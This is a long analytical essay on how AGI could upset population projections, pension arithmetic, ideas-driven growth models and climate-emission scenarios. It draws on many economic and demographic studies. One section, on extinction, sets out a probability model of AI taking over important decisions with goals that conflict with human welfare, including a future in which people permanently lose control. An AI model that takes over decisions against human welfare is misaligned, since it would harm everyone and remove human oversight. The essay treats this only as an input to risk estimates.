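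The effect of higher income on births is harder to judge, because a higher wage lets parents support more children but also means they give up more pay for each hour spent on them. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an ageing economy in which better AI raises wages and, modestly, births. In the model, longer lives reduce births because people save more for retirement, so a medical breakthrough would add somewhat fewer people than the calculation above suggests. If AI is a close enough substitute for labour, it lowers births instead. Yango considers this case empirically implausible, but bases that judgement on estimates from existing automation. AGI would be a much closer substitute, so the case may apply to it. The model also assumes that everyone of working age receives company profits, but many people who lost their jobs to AI would not.

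Artificial wombs have the least evidence behind them. In 2017, researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks, which is far from replacing a pregnancy. The history of IVF and related treatments suggests that adoption would be slow. According to the United Nations' *Population, technology and research in the context of sustainable development* (2026), these treatments had produced over 10 million babies by 2018, forty years after the first. That is about 0.2 percent of all births in the period. Artificial wombs would also spare parents only the nine months of pregnancy, not the roughly eighteen years of raising a child.

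### The case for fewer births

Making children cheaper to raise won't increase birth rates much if people have lost interest in having them. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, attribute the decline in rich countries to "shifting priorities", as work, leisure and other pursuits have come to compete with parenthood. Endless personalised entertainment and AI companions would add to that competition.

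AI companions are too new to have had a clear effect on birth statistics, so the nearest precedent is the smartphone. From 2007 to early 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network. Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, compared 914 counties where the network reached over 90 percent of people with 1,399 where it reached under 10 percent. They estimate that access to the iPhone cut births by 4.5 to 8 percent among teenagers and by 3.2 to 6.6 percent among women aged 20 to 24, and that it explains a third to a half of the fall in American fertility between 2007 and 2011. Coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which didn't yet sell the iPhone, had no such effect.

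In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, Dowd objects that AT&T built its network where people were richer and more urban, and that the 2008 recession may have hit those places differently. After the economists reweighted the comparison counties to resemble the others, one of their two methods relied on the equivalent of only 77 comparison counties. Dowd also notes that only 12 to 13 percent of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone even in 2011. For total births in that age group to fall by 3.2 to 6.6 percent, births among owners would have had to fall by roughly 25 to 50 percent, unless the phones also affected people who didn't own one. The estimate is probably too high, but smartphones may still have reduced births later, once most young people had one and could do more with it.

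Studies of industrial robots show how families and births are affected when machines take some people's jobs. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2024) found that American regions with more robots had more divorce and cohabitation and fewer births within marriage, but no change in overall fertility. In its review of earlier research, *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, 2023) reports that unemployment and insecure work usually lower births, especially where the state gives the unemployed little support. American births also did not recover when employment did after the 2008 recession, possibly because many of the new jobs were worse.

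Job losses can reduce births a generation later. *Childhood Shocks and Fertility* follows Finnish children whose parents lost jobs in plant closures in the early 1990s. Sons of fathers who lost their jobs were 1.7 percentage points less likely to have become parents by age 43. A wave of job losses around 2030 could therefore still lower births in the 2050s.

All of these workers became worse off in a society where most other people still had jobs. If nobody needed a job and everyone had an income, losing one might no longer make a man less attractive as a husband or a couple more anxious about the future. The evidence gives some reason to expect fewer births while AI displaces part of the workforce. It provides very little basis for predicting births in a world where almost nobody works, the case Sumner declined to predict.

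### Migration

Migration changes national populations but not the world total, at least directly, and it can respond to AI faster than births or deaths can. The UN Population Division expects immigration to soften population decline in 50 countries.

Many migrants move for work. If machines filled the jobs, rich countries would have less reason to admit them, and immigration might not soften those countries' population decline. But the United Nations estimates that only 15 percent of the world's people have access to AI, so its gains could widen the gap between rich and poor countries and give more people a reason to leave home. Governments would decide which effect was larger, and they can change immigration rules in a year. Even a 2040 population projection for a country like Canada, whose growth depends on immigration, is therefore partly a guess about policy.

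### Extinction as a branch of the projection

Population momentum offers no protection against extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out the risk as a series of forks. Transformative AI arrives in the period with probability p₁. If it does, it takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, they may still come to conflict with it later, and p₄ is the probability that the AI can't correct them. Adding the two paths to disaster gives

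p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If every probability is one half, the paths contribute 12.5 and 6.25 percent, or about 19 percent in total. With p₁ at 20 percent and the others at 10 percent, the total is 0.38 percent. Growiec and Prettner stress that these inputs are illustrations, since nobody has asked experts to estimate them separately. Their "doom" also includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, and those people would still be part of the population.

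A demographer would include extinction in a projection by multiplying the projected population by the probability that humanity is still alive. If the 19 percent referred only to extinction, the average for 2100 would fall from 10.2 billion to 8.3 billion. That average would be useless for planning, because the actual population would be either near 10 billion or zero.

Any risk of extinction above 2.5 percent would lower the bottom of the UN's 95 percent interval for population to zero, because the interval leaves out 2.5 percent of the possibilities at each end. According to Growiec and Prettner, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the risk of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent in March 2026, with about 3 points of that from AI. For anyone who accepts a figure like that, the UN's interval covers only the futures in which humanity survives.

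The timing of the risk also matters. If a 19 percent risk built up evenly from 2040 to 2100, the risk by 2050 would be about 3.4 percent. That would be enough to put the lower end of the range for 2050 at zero, but the central figure would hardly change.

### Would digital minds count?

AGI might also lead to digital minds, either AI systems that have experiences or computer emulations of human brains. Nobody knows whether software can have experiences. If it can, one might want to count digital minds as part of the population. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that such minds could reproduce as fast as anyone could copy them onto new hardware. If a million of them doubled in number every year, they would outnumber ten billion people in just over 13 years.

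The cohort-component method would be of little use for projecting the number of digital minds. A copy has no childhood, and its owner can pause it for a decade or delete it and restore it from a backup. It is also unclear what counts as one mind. If one AI system holds a million conversations at once, a census taker could record one mind or a million. If a scan destroys a man's brain while copying it, the census taker would have to decide whether to count him as dead or as a migrant to the digital population.

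In Growiec and Prettner's equations, the total mental work that people do grows with the number of people, while the work that software does grows with the amount of computing hardware. This suggests that a census of digital minds would largely be an inventory of computers, divided by the amount of computing one mind needs. It would be useful to an electricity company but not to a water company or a school. The UN's projections cover only human beings, so digital minds wouldn't make them wrong. It would make more sense to publish a separate count of digital minds than to add the two together.

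### Which figures hold for 10, 25 and 75 years

If AGI arrived in 2030 and immediately halved births, the world population in 2036 would be about 5 percent below the UN's projection. If it halved death rates instead, the population would be at most 2 or 3 percent above the projection. These errors would grow in later years, much faster for some figures than for others.

| Years ahead | Robust, barring catastrophe | Exposed to AGI |
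|---|---|---|
| 10 | World total; numbers of adults and pensioners | Births; school intakes; countries that depend on migration |
| 25 | Adults over 25, except the very old; world total to within about 10 percent | Children; people over 80; most national totals with high migration |
| 75 | A minimum number of over-75s, if death rates don't rise | World total; age structure; ranking of countries by size |

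Ordinary uncertainty about birth rates is a bigger reason than AGI to doubt projections of world population for the middle of the century. It explains why the UN's figures imply 9.9 billion people in 2056, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect 9.0 billion. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that finds global fertility is probably already below replacement. The gap of 0.9 billion between the two projections is about two thirds of the reduction that halving births from 2035 would cause by 2056. By 2100, though, at least three quarters of the people in the UN's total will have been born after 2026, and even a moderate effect of AGI on fertility would change the total by more than the 700 million correction that the UN made over a decade.

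## Whether population would still determine prosperity

Readers could draw the wrong conclusions about prosperity even from a correct projection of the population in 2100. People who worry about a shrinking population mostly expect that living standards will stop rising, because fewer people have fewer new ideas, and that there will be too few workers to support pensioners. Both fears assume that only people can do research and other work, but AGI would be able to do the cognitive parts.

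### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Charles Jones points out in *AI and Economic Growth* that making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, but one new idea can help any number of workers. Living standards therefore depend on how many ideas people have ever had, and a larger population finds more of them.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what follows if the population shrinks forever. In his simplest model, knowledge grows in proportion to the number of people, so

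growth of income per person = g × (population / today's population)

where g is today's growth rate. If the population falls at a rate d, growth falls at the same rate, and income approaches a ceiling:

final income = today's income × e^(g/d)

If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year and income starts out growing by 1 percent a year, income can rise to at most e, or about 2.7, times today's level. Such a population does only as much research in its entire future as today's population could do in 100 years, so income rises only as much as it would in a century of 1 percent growth.

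The ceiling is lower if ideas also get harder to find. On the estimates by Bloom and colleagues, it is roughly

final income = today's income × (1 + 3g/d)^(1/3)

which gives 1.6 times today's income. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, the same evidence gives about 1.9 times. The table shows the ceilings when growth starts at 1 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in population | Ceiling if ideas get harder to find | Ceiling if they don't |
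|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 1.9 to 2.5 times today's income | 7.4 times |
| 1 percent | 1.6 to 1.9 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 percent | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 1.6 times |

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. It happens because the population keeps shrinking. A small but constant population would keep having ideas, and its income would rise without limit, though ever more slowly if ideas got harder to find.

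The effect is also very slow. Jones reports that knowledge would take 85 to 250 years to get halfway to its ceiling if the population fell by 0.5 percent a year. At 1 percent, his formulas give roughly 50 to 100 years. For a projection to 2100, the useful comparison is with a constant population, where ideas would also be getting harder to find. By the cube-root formula, the shrinking society would be only about 2 percent poorer than that after 30 years and 10 percent poorer after 100. Weil (2026) uses simulations in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* and similarly concludes that the effect is probably negative but small, and arrives only after a long adjustment.

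A larger slowdown could come from the other sources of growth running out. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, cite a separate calculation by Jones that population growth supplied only 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent yearly growth in living standards over the past 75 years. The rest came from better education, a rising share of people in research and a better use of talent, and none of these gains can continue forever. So anyone who assumes 2 percent growth to 2100 is already relying on sources other than population for most of it.

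### Research without people

AI could supply research labor even as the population shrinks, because an economy can build more machines to do research. In GovAI's seminar transcript *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the economist Benjamin Jones describes a model with fully automated research, in which the population decline that causes stagnation in the Empty Planet scenario has no effect on the growth of ideas.

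Partial automation might also be enough. Suppose machines and people each account for a fixed share of spending on research. Then

growth of research = machines' share × growth of machine research − people's share × decline of human research

If machine research grows by 10 percent a year and the number of human researchers falls by 1 percent a year, total research still grows as long as the machmachine share of research exceeds about 9 percent. Growth of 5 percent a year, roughly the pace that has kept living standards rising steadily, requires a machine share of about 55 percent.

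That calculation assumes that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. If the two are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and people's tasks account for half of research spending, even unlimited machine research only doubles total research output. In Jones's model, permanently doubling what each researcher achieves raises the ceiling on income from 1.6 times today's level to 1.9 times. So if a tool helps researchers without replacing them, the Empty Planet result still holds, but income levels off somewhat higher.

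Almeida and colleagues similarly found that when they modelled AI as making researchers more productive, growth exploded only if the population was growing, and collapsed if it was shrinking. If AI instead added to the effective number of researchers, growth could explode, collapse or stay constant, depending on how hard ideas were to find. If AI helped in building on earlier discoveries, any explosion was brief. They concluded that a growth explosion was not imminent and would need an unlikely combination of parameters.

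Their conclusion says little about AGI, however, because they had set it aside at the start as something that "still only exists in the realms of science fiction". (They also describe Jones's 85 to 250 years as the time until growth reaches zero. In his model, growth approaches zero but never gets there.)

Population could still matter even if machines took over nearly all tasks, because spending would shift to the few that only people can do. Benjamin Jones describes one such future in which people still earn about two thirds of all income, as they did in the twentieth century. The share of tasks that AI does is therefore a poor guide to whether population still matters, which depends on how much output would rise if there were more people to do the remaining tasks.

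### Workers per pensioner

The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 people of working age, usually 15 to 64 or 20 to 64. Most warnings about pensions are based on it. The UN projects that by 2050 people over 65 will make up 30 to 40 percent of the population in China, Japan and South Korea. A country with 35 percent over 65 and 50 percent of working age has a ratio of 70, or about 1.4 people of working age for each older person.

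Where today's workers pay for today's pensions, the ratio feeds directly into the contribution rate:

contribution rate = (average pension / average wage) × (pensioners / workers)

If the average pension is half the average wage, 30 pensioners per 100 workers require 15 percent of wages, and 70 require 35 percent.

The ratio leaves out children, who also need support. *Experts*, an article by Population Connection, which campaigns for smaller populations, quotes a warning that more births would raise the total number of dependants for about twenty years, until the children started work. Weil likewise calculates that a return to replacement fertility would lower American living standards for several decades. A baby boom that began today would therefore come too late to help with pensions in the 2040s.

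AI could help sooner by raising how much each worker produces. It would hardly alter the dependency ratio by 2050 unless death rates or migration changed greatly. If real wages doubled and pensions kept only their purchasing power, the contribution rate would fall from 35 percent to 17.5 percent. If pensions rose in line with wages, as many systems require, it would stay at 35 percent. If AI shifted income from workers to the owners of machines, wages would be a poor tax base, and a country with a high dependency ratio could have a bankrupt pension fund even while producing more than enough for everyone.

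### A labour shortage and mass unemployment

The Vox article *Which matters more for the economy — babies or robots?* describes two popular fears that seem to contradict each other. One is that falling birth rates will leave too few people to do the work, and the other is that AI will take most or all of the jobs. Scott Alexander argues that they can't both be the problem, because a shortage of workers doesn't matter if machines can do the work.

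His argument works if any worker can do any job, but most can't, at least not quickly. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 workers today, 60 in offices and 40 in hands-on work such as nursing and building. By 2040, smaller generations have cut both groups by a tenth, to 54 and 36. AI has reduced office jobs to 40, while an ageing population has raised the need for hands-on workers to 44.

| | Office work | Hands-on work | Total |
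|---|---|---|---|
| Workers today | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Workers in 2040 | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Jobs in 2040 | 40 | 44 | 84 |
| Result | 14 without jobs | 8 jobs unfilled | 6 more workers than jobs |

If nobody can change occupations, this country has about 16 percent unemployment and too few nurses. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues also combines high unemployment with a shortage of hands-on workers. Retraining would help, but a 58-year-old accountant may retire before qualifying as a nurse.

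Both problems raise the contributions a pension fund needs. Suppose this country has 40 pensioners now and 50 in 2040, each with a pension worth half the average wage. Ageing alone raises the contribution rate from 20 percent to about 28 percent. If only 76 people are in work, the rate rises to about 33 percent.

Labour shortages and surpluses can also occur in different countries. According to Economics Observatory, more middle-income countries are ageing before they have built up the productivity, public finances and institutions to cope. Such a country might be unable to afford the robots its hospitals need while office workers elsewhere lose their jobs. A shortage in the 2030s could also turn into a surplus in the 2050s, after voters had raised taxes and admitted migrants to deal with the shortage.

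Alexander was writing about 2100, though, and his case is stronger for that date. If AGI comes with cheap and capable robots, no sector would be short of labour for long, and 70 years is enough time for machines to spread to poorer countries. The remaining question would be who owns the machines, which can't be inferred from population size.

### What earlier baby busts did to output

Many countries have already been through large falls in births, so economists can check whether output suffered. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, a July 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues compared birth rates in 107 countries in 1950 with economic growth from 1970 to 2020. The twenty-year gap allows time for babies to reach working age. It also reduces the risk of mistaking cause for effect, since growth after 1970 could not have lowered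 births in 1950. The economists controlled for each country's initial income and its numbers of younger and older workers.

NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) finds that countries with one fewer birth per 100 people had about 26 percent more output per working-age person by 2020, but practically the same total output. The pattern also appeared across 722 local labour markets in the United States, where lower birth rates went with about 15 log points (16 percent) of extra wage growth from 1960 to 2020.

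Acemoglu and colleagues think that a shortage of young workers pushes firms to develop and adopt labour-saving technology. Countries with lower birth rates exported more high-tech goods, took out a larger share of their patents in computing, and had faster growth in a measure of overall productivity. For US industries, the productivity estimates were too noisy to show any effect.

Deaths in the Second World War provided another test, because the soldiers who died were mostly young men, while civilians died at all ages. Across 31 countries, each 1 percent of the population that died as soldiers was associated with about 9 or 10 percent higher income per person in 1985. Civilian deaths were associated with slightly lower incomes, though that estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This evidence suggests that a shortage of young workers encourages automation, while a smaller population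 by itself does not. But the sample is small, and the war changed much else in the countries that lost the most soldiers.

The main result is also weaker than it first appears. When the economists controlled for education, urbanisation and world region together, the 26 percent fell to about 4 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparing each country only with its own past gave about 9 percent, also statistically insignificant. They find this unsurprising, because two periods per country are too few to estimate a separate trend for each country. The American results held up better.

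The finding about total output is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 22 percent less output to 30 percent more. By the study's method, the smaller workforce alone would have cut output by about 14 percent, so the data are consistent with low birth rates reducing a country's output by that much.

In *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum*, a collection of outside experts' comments for journalists, Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig (2026) disagree about how convincing the historical analysis is and doubt that it applies to today's demographic change. Prettner praises the methods and finds the result plausible, though not entirely new. Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, doubts the mechanism, because a country with fewer people also has fewer customers, and firms buy robots to make things that people will buy. He cites Acemoglu's own earlier work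 with Joshua Linn, which found that a growing market for medicines led to more new medicines.

The study also doesn't contradict Jones. A country with few births can use ideas from everywhere else, and the number of people looking for ideas worldwide grew from 1950 to 2020. Comparing countries therefore can't show what would happen if the number of researchers fell everywhere.

The study matters for anyone looking for signs of AGI in economic statistics. If firms have always responded to missing workers by automating, a country's economy could keep growing without AGI even as its workforce shrank. Such growth would be weaker evidence of AGI than it looks, unless it were much faster than growth during earlier baby busts.

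### Why some economists still worry

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect population decline to bring slow growth. They acknowledge that "all of this could change with AI", but they don't count on it and warn against pretending to know whether it will. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, calls it an amazing coincidence that smart machines are arriving just as humanity stops replacing itself. If the machines arrive late or are less capable than their makers expect, the problems of population decline return.

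A delay in AI's arrival would matter less for the production of ideas than for pensions. If AI researchers arrived in 2056 instead of 2026, the shrinking population would have reduced income per person by about 2 percent by then, on the calculation above. Pensions would come under strain sooner, because the people who will retire by 2050 are already in middle age.

Public debt would also keep building up while a country waited for AI to raise growth. In Works in Progress' *The economics of the baby bust*, Fernández-Villaverde says that a fast fall in population affects total output, which determines whether a country can pay its pensions and service its debts. Suppose a government owes one year's output, pays 2 percent interest and lets the interest accumulate. If the workforce stays constant and output per worker grows by 1.5 percent a year, the debt reaches about 116 percent of output after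 30 years. If productivity grows at the same rate but the workforce shrinks by 1.5 percent a year, total output stays almost constant and the debt reaches about 181 percent. An extra 2 points of annual growth from AI would hold the shrinking country's debt near its starting share of output, so even modest gains from AI would solve this problem if they came soon enough.

Acemoglu (2026) is more optimistic about ageing, but argues in *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World* that societies still need to invest in technology and adapt their institutions to longer lives.

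If AGI did all the work, population would still affect income per person, but in the opposite direction to Jones's model. Machines would determine total output, so each additional person would reduce everyone else's share. A world of 5 billion people would have twice the income per person of a world of 10 billion. At 10 percent annual growth, though, the larger world would reach the smaller world's initial level in about seven years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. Forecasters of living standards could therefore reasonably ignore the differences between population projections.

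In their 2025 book *After the Spike*, the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that depopulation would slow progress, but also that a good life is valuable to the person who lives it. Fast growth doesn't answer the second argument. If they are right, a world with 5 billion people in 2100 instead of 10 billion would lack something important, even if machines made everyone in it rich. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to care about the size of the population, though philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born lose anything.

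## Climate, energy and resource projections under AGI

A projection of global warming combines an estimate of how much carbon dioxide (CO₂) people will emit with an estimate of how much those emissions will warm the planet. AGI could make the emissions estimate badly wrong, because emissions depend on population, output and technology. The warming those emissions cause depends on physics, so AGI won't change how much heat a tonne of CO₂ traps.

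The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), from the UN's panel of climate scientists, describes a near-linear relationship between global temperature and the total CO₂ people have emitted. Open Risk Manual's *Transient Climate Response to Cumulative CO2 Emissions* quotes the panel's best estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Warming stops only when net emissions reach zero.

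Policies take decades to noticeably affect the temperature because warming depends on total emissions over time, not yearly emissions. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculated the warming in seven new scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC report. In the strictest scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C around mid-century. In the scenario that keeps 2025 climate policies unchanged, warming passes 2°C at about the same time. The gap is much wider by 2100, when warming is 1.6°C in the strictest scenario and 2.9°C under 2025 policies.

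AGI could also help people lower the temperature by making it cheap to remove CO₂ from the air or to reflect sunlight with particles in the stratosphere. Removing 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂ at an assumed $200 a tonne (today's machines cost several times more) would cost $200 trillion, or nearly two years of current world output. If output grew by 15 percent a year for a decade and by 2 percent a year after that, the same removal in 2100 would cost about six weeks of output. Reflecting sunlight would cost less, but people would have to keep replacing the particles. If they stopped, most of the suppressed warming would return within a decade or two.

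### Emissions in a fast-growing economy

In the Kaya identity, the two energy factors multiply to the economy's carbon intensity, its CO₂ per unit of output. So

emissions = output × carbon intensity

If output grows at rate g, carbon intensity has to fall by 1 − 1/(1 + g) a year to keep emissions level. That is about 2 percent a year at 2 percent growth and 13 percent at 15 percent growth. The last column of the table assumes that growth speeds up but carbon intensity keeps falling by 2 percent a year.

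| Growth of output | Yearly fall in carbon intensity that keeps emissions level | Emissions after ten years if it falls by 2 percent (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2.0 percent | 1.0 |
| 4 percent | 3.8 percent | 1.2 |
| 15 percent | 13.0 percent | 3.3 |
| 30 percent | 23.1 percent | 11.3 |

The International Energy Agency's *Stepping up the pace of change?* describes a scenario in which energy-related emissions peak at just over 38 billion tonnes a year and fall below 30 billion by 2050. A decade of 15 percent annual economic growth would instead raise them from 38 billion to about 126 billion tonnes a year, if carbon intensity fell no faster than 2 percent a year. Emissions reach about that level in 2100 under SSP5-8.5, the most extreme of the older climate scenarios.

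Even so, the boom would quadruple output while adding only about 400 billion tonnes more than level emissions would have, which would raise the temperature by a further 0.18°C. Most of the extra warming would come afterwards, since each further decade at 126 billion tonnes a year would add 0.57°C, compared with 0.17°C at today's rate. If the boom ran from 2030 to 2040 and emissions then stayed level, the temperature projection for 2050 would be more than half a degree too low.

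Fast growth need not raise emissions. If every additional power station and factory runs without emissions while the old ones keep running, emissions stay level at any growth rate. Carbon intensity then falls by 2 percent a year when the economy grows by 2 percent, and by 13 percent when it grows by 15 percent. No large economy has sustained a 13 percent annual decline for long, but in this case it would not require closing existing plants. After ten years of 15 percent growth, three quarters of the economy would be new, so emissions would depend mainly on what was cheapest and quickest to build during the boom.

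If energy use kept pace with output at 15 percent growth, clean energy would still have to expand many times faster than it does now to meet the added demand. Figures in *Will falling populations reshape energy demand?*, a Wood Mackenzie article by Flowers, Thompson and colleagues, imply that the world now uses about 664 exajoules of energy a year, a steady flow of 21 terawatts. At that growth rate, it would need another 3 terawatts in the first year alone, while the solar panels installed in 2024 supply about 0.1 terawatts on average. Electricity does more useful work than the same amount of energy in coal or oil, which narrows the gap but does not close it. Coal and gas would face much the same problem, because mines, pipelines and turbines also take years to build.

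### How climate scenarios treat AI

Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* that AI could affect all the drivers in the SSPs, the storylines behind most climate scenarios. The Stockholm Environment Institute, where most of them work, summarised their view as AI being able to "quickly render today's scenarios obsolete". Rylander (2024) reports in *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?* that Carlsen sees three possibilities: researchers might stop making long-term predictions, assemble scenarios more flexibly from a database of influencing factors, or use AI to help construct scenarios.

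In *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Fan, Wilson and colleagues found only a passing reference to digital technology in the SSP storylines, in SSP5, and called the omission remarkable. To fill the gap, they measured digital transformation in 62 countries from 2003 to 2020, using a UN index that combines internet infrastructure, digital skills and online public services. They estimated how the index had varied with income per person, research spending and population, then used the SSPs' figures for those three variables to project it to 2050.

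In 2050, the share of people living in countries with low or very low digital transformation ranges from 5 percent in SSP5 to 45 percent in SSP3. In SSP2, Sub-Saharan Africa doesn't pass North America's 2020 level until 2085. These results are a useful caution against assuming that new technology reaches everyone quickly. But in this method income drives technology and never the reverse, so the method can't show how AGI would change the SSPs. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that AGI would magnify the uncertainty and recommend separate work on breaks with historical trends.

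*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, a 2026 preprint, relies on expert judgement instead of past data. Its researchers used interviews, workshops and surveys to ask 17 people from universities, NGOs and technology companies how AI might change energy supply and demand by 2040. The table gives some of the answers, with the 20th percentile as the low estimate and the 80th as the high one.

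| Effect of AI by 2040 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity use, as a share of all electricity in 2024 | 3.2% | 10.4% | 26.9% |
| Efficiency of fossil fuel extraction | +5.2% | +11.0% | +55.3% |
| Cost of renewable energy | −1.7% | −16.3% | −40.2% |
| Cost of carbon capture and storage | 0 | −12.6% | −38.1% |
| Demand for material goods | −16.1% | +27.5% | +86.5% |

The researchers combined such values into four scenarios. AI spreads very fast in "AI Race", disappoints in "AI Flop", works against climate goals in a third scenario and supports them in the fourth. When they ran the scenarios through a model of the global energy system, cumulative emissions to 2040 ranged from 1.4 percent below to 11 percent above a baseline without AI. If the baseline is roughly 600 billion tonnes, an 11 percent increase is 66 billion tonnes, which would warm the planet by 0.03°C.

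That effect is small, but 2040 is early, and the experts were not describing explosive growth. In their high estimate, people demand 87 percent more material goods, whereas a decade of 15 percent annual growth would quadruple output.

Estimates of AI's effect on energy demand span a wider range over longer horizons. *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, a preprint by Wilson, Krey and colleagues, starts from the middle-of-the-road scenario SSP2 and adjusts energy demand up or down to 2050 for digital technology's effects on transport, buildings and industry. In its extreme cases for one European region, truck freight uses 17 percent more or 17 percent less energy. Worldwide, the case where digital technology raises energy demand most needs about twice as much electricity in 2050 as the case where it lowers demand most. The resulting uncertainty about energy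 demand and emissions is about as large as that from all the demographic, economic and technological differences among existing climate pathways.

Most of this risk comes from how people use the technology. Wilson and colleagues put the emission risks from applications in transport and buildings at five times those from data centres and other infrastructure. For example, cheap, convenient ride-hailing could draw people off buses and trains. They also identify a gap in their own field, since several economists have estimated how much AI will add to GDP without estimating the resulting emissions.

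Projected electricity use for AI depends heavily on how strongly demand for AI computing responds to income. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI computing to GCAM, a model of energy and land markets, and ran it for the United States. In their baseline, AI data centres use 830 terawatt-hours in 2050, about a tenth of American electricity. Changing how strongly customers respond to price moved that figure by no more than 5 percent. The baseline also assumes that 1 percent more income raises demand for AI computing by 2.5 percent. Changing that assumption to 3.5 percent increased the data centres' electricity use by about 150 percent.

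The baseline assumes that doubling income would lead to 5.7 times as much AI computing. Whether electricity use also rose would depend on how fast chips improved, and Kim and colleagues found that rapid improvement could hold electricity demand down for decades. Their paper's title refers to "post-AGI scaling", but AI doesn't raise income in their model.

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design of the new scenarios for the next IPCC report, which update the SSPs without adding AGI. According to Hausfather, most of the updated storylines have more people than the old ones, and most have 10 to 25 percent lower income per person in 2100. The range of warming has narrowed from 1.5–4.7°C to 1.6–3.3°C. The scenario developers assign no probabilities and accept that the future could fall outside their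 range.

SSP5-8.5 was dropped partly because solar power, wind and batteries had become so cheap that a century of expanding coal use was no longer plausible. New technology has therefore already made one famous climate projection obsolete, by lowering carbon intensity. Hausfather, however, attributes only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap in projected warming between SSP5-8.5 and today's policies to real progress, and the rest to SSP5-8.5 never having been very likely.

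### What happens when AI raises growth

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added an AI sector to DICE, a model of the economy and climate that economists have used since the 1990s. In their version, AI speeds up innovation and automates work, which raises output and energy use. It also lowers the carbon intensity of the whole economy somewhat and helps people adapt to a hotter climate. They compared a world without extra AI growth with one where AI resembles earlier information technology and one where it resembles an industrial revolution. The table shows their results under weak climate policy.

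| | No AI boost | Like information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Damage from one more tonne of CO₂ in 2050 | $166 | $126 | $425 |

Damage per tonne falls in the milder case because better adaptation outweighs the additional warming. In the industrial-revolution case, damage per tonne more than doubles and total warming reaches 4.2°C.

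Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) make the optimistic case in *Green and intelligent*, estimating how much AI could cut emissions from power, food and mobility. Ye and colleagues assume that AI cuts emissions by 3 billion tonnes in 2035, midway between the estimates by Stern and colleagues and the IEA. To offset its own effects fully, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by 28 percent in the milder case and by 90 percent in the other, at no extra cost.

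With the carbon tax that maximises welfare in the model, the industrial-revolution economy reaches net zero by 2100, while the economy without AI still emits 23 percent of what it would without cuts. Climate costs offset about a quarter of AI's economic gains under weak policy and about 1 percent under the tax. The same growth can therefore accompany either 4.2°C of warming or net-zero emissions, so a forecaster who knew how AGI would affect output would still have to predict carbon policy.

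MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) summarises similar work by John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk with another climate simulator, En-ROADS. In the simulator, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 to 3.6°C if AI eventually raises world output by 25 percent. The emissions from running AI add only about 0.1°C. Sterman also objects to counting on future inventions, because AI's emissions come now, emissions cuts from those inventions would come after long delays, and lost ice sheets would not refreeze.

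Neither exercise tests explosive growth. The fastest growth in the DICE scenarios is 4.1 percent a year, well short of the 15 percent that economists have modelled for an extreme AI scenario. Both exercises are also built in a way that tends to raise emissions. In the version of DICE that Ye and colleagues use, AI doesn't lower the cost of ordinary emission cuts, such as replacing a gas plant with solar panels and batteries. The experts behind the 2026 preprint thought AI might make renewables up to 40 percent cheaper by 2040, and AGI might make them cheaper still. The models give good reason to reject the idea that AI will solve climate change without policy, but they are a much weaker guide to how high emissions would go in a world that could redesign and rebuild its energy system in a decade.

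### Fewer people, nearly the same warming

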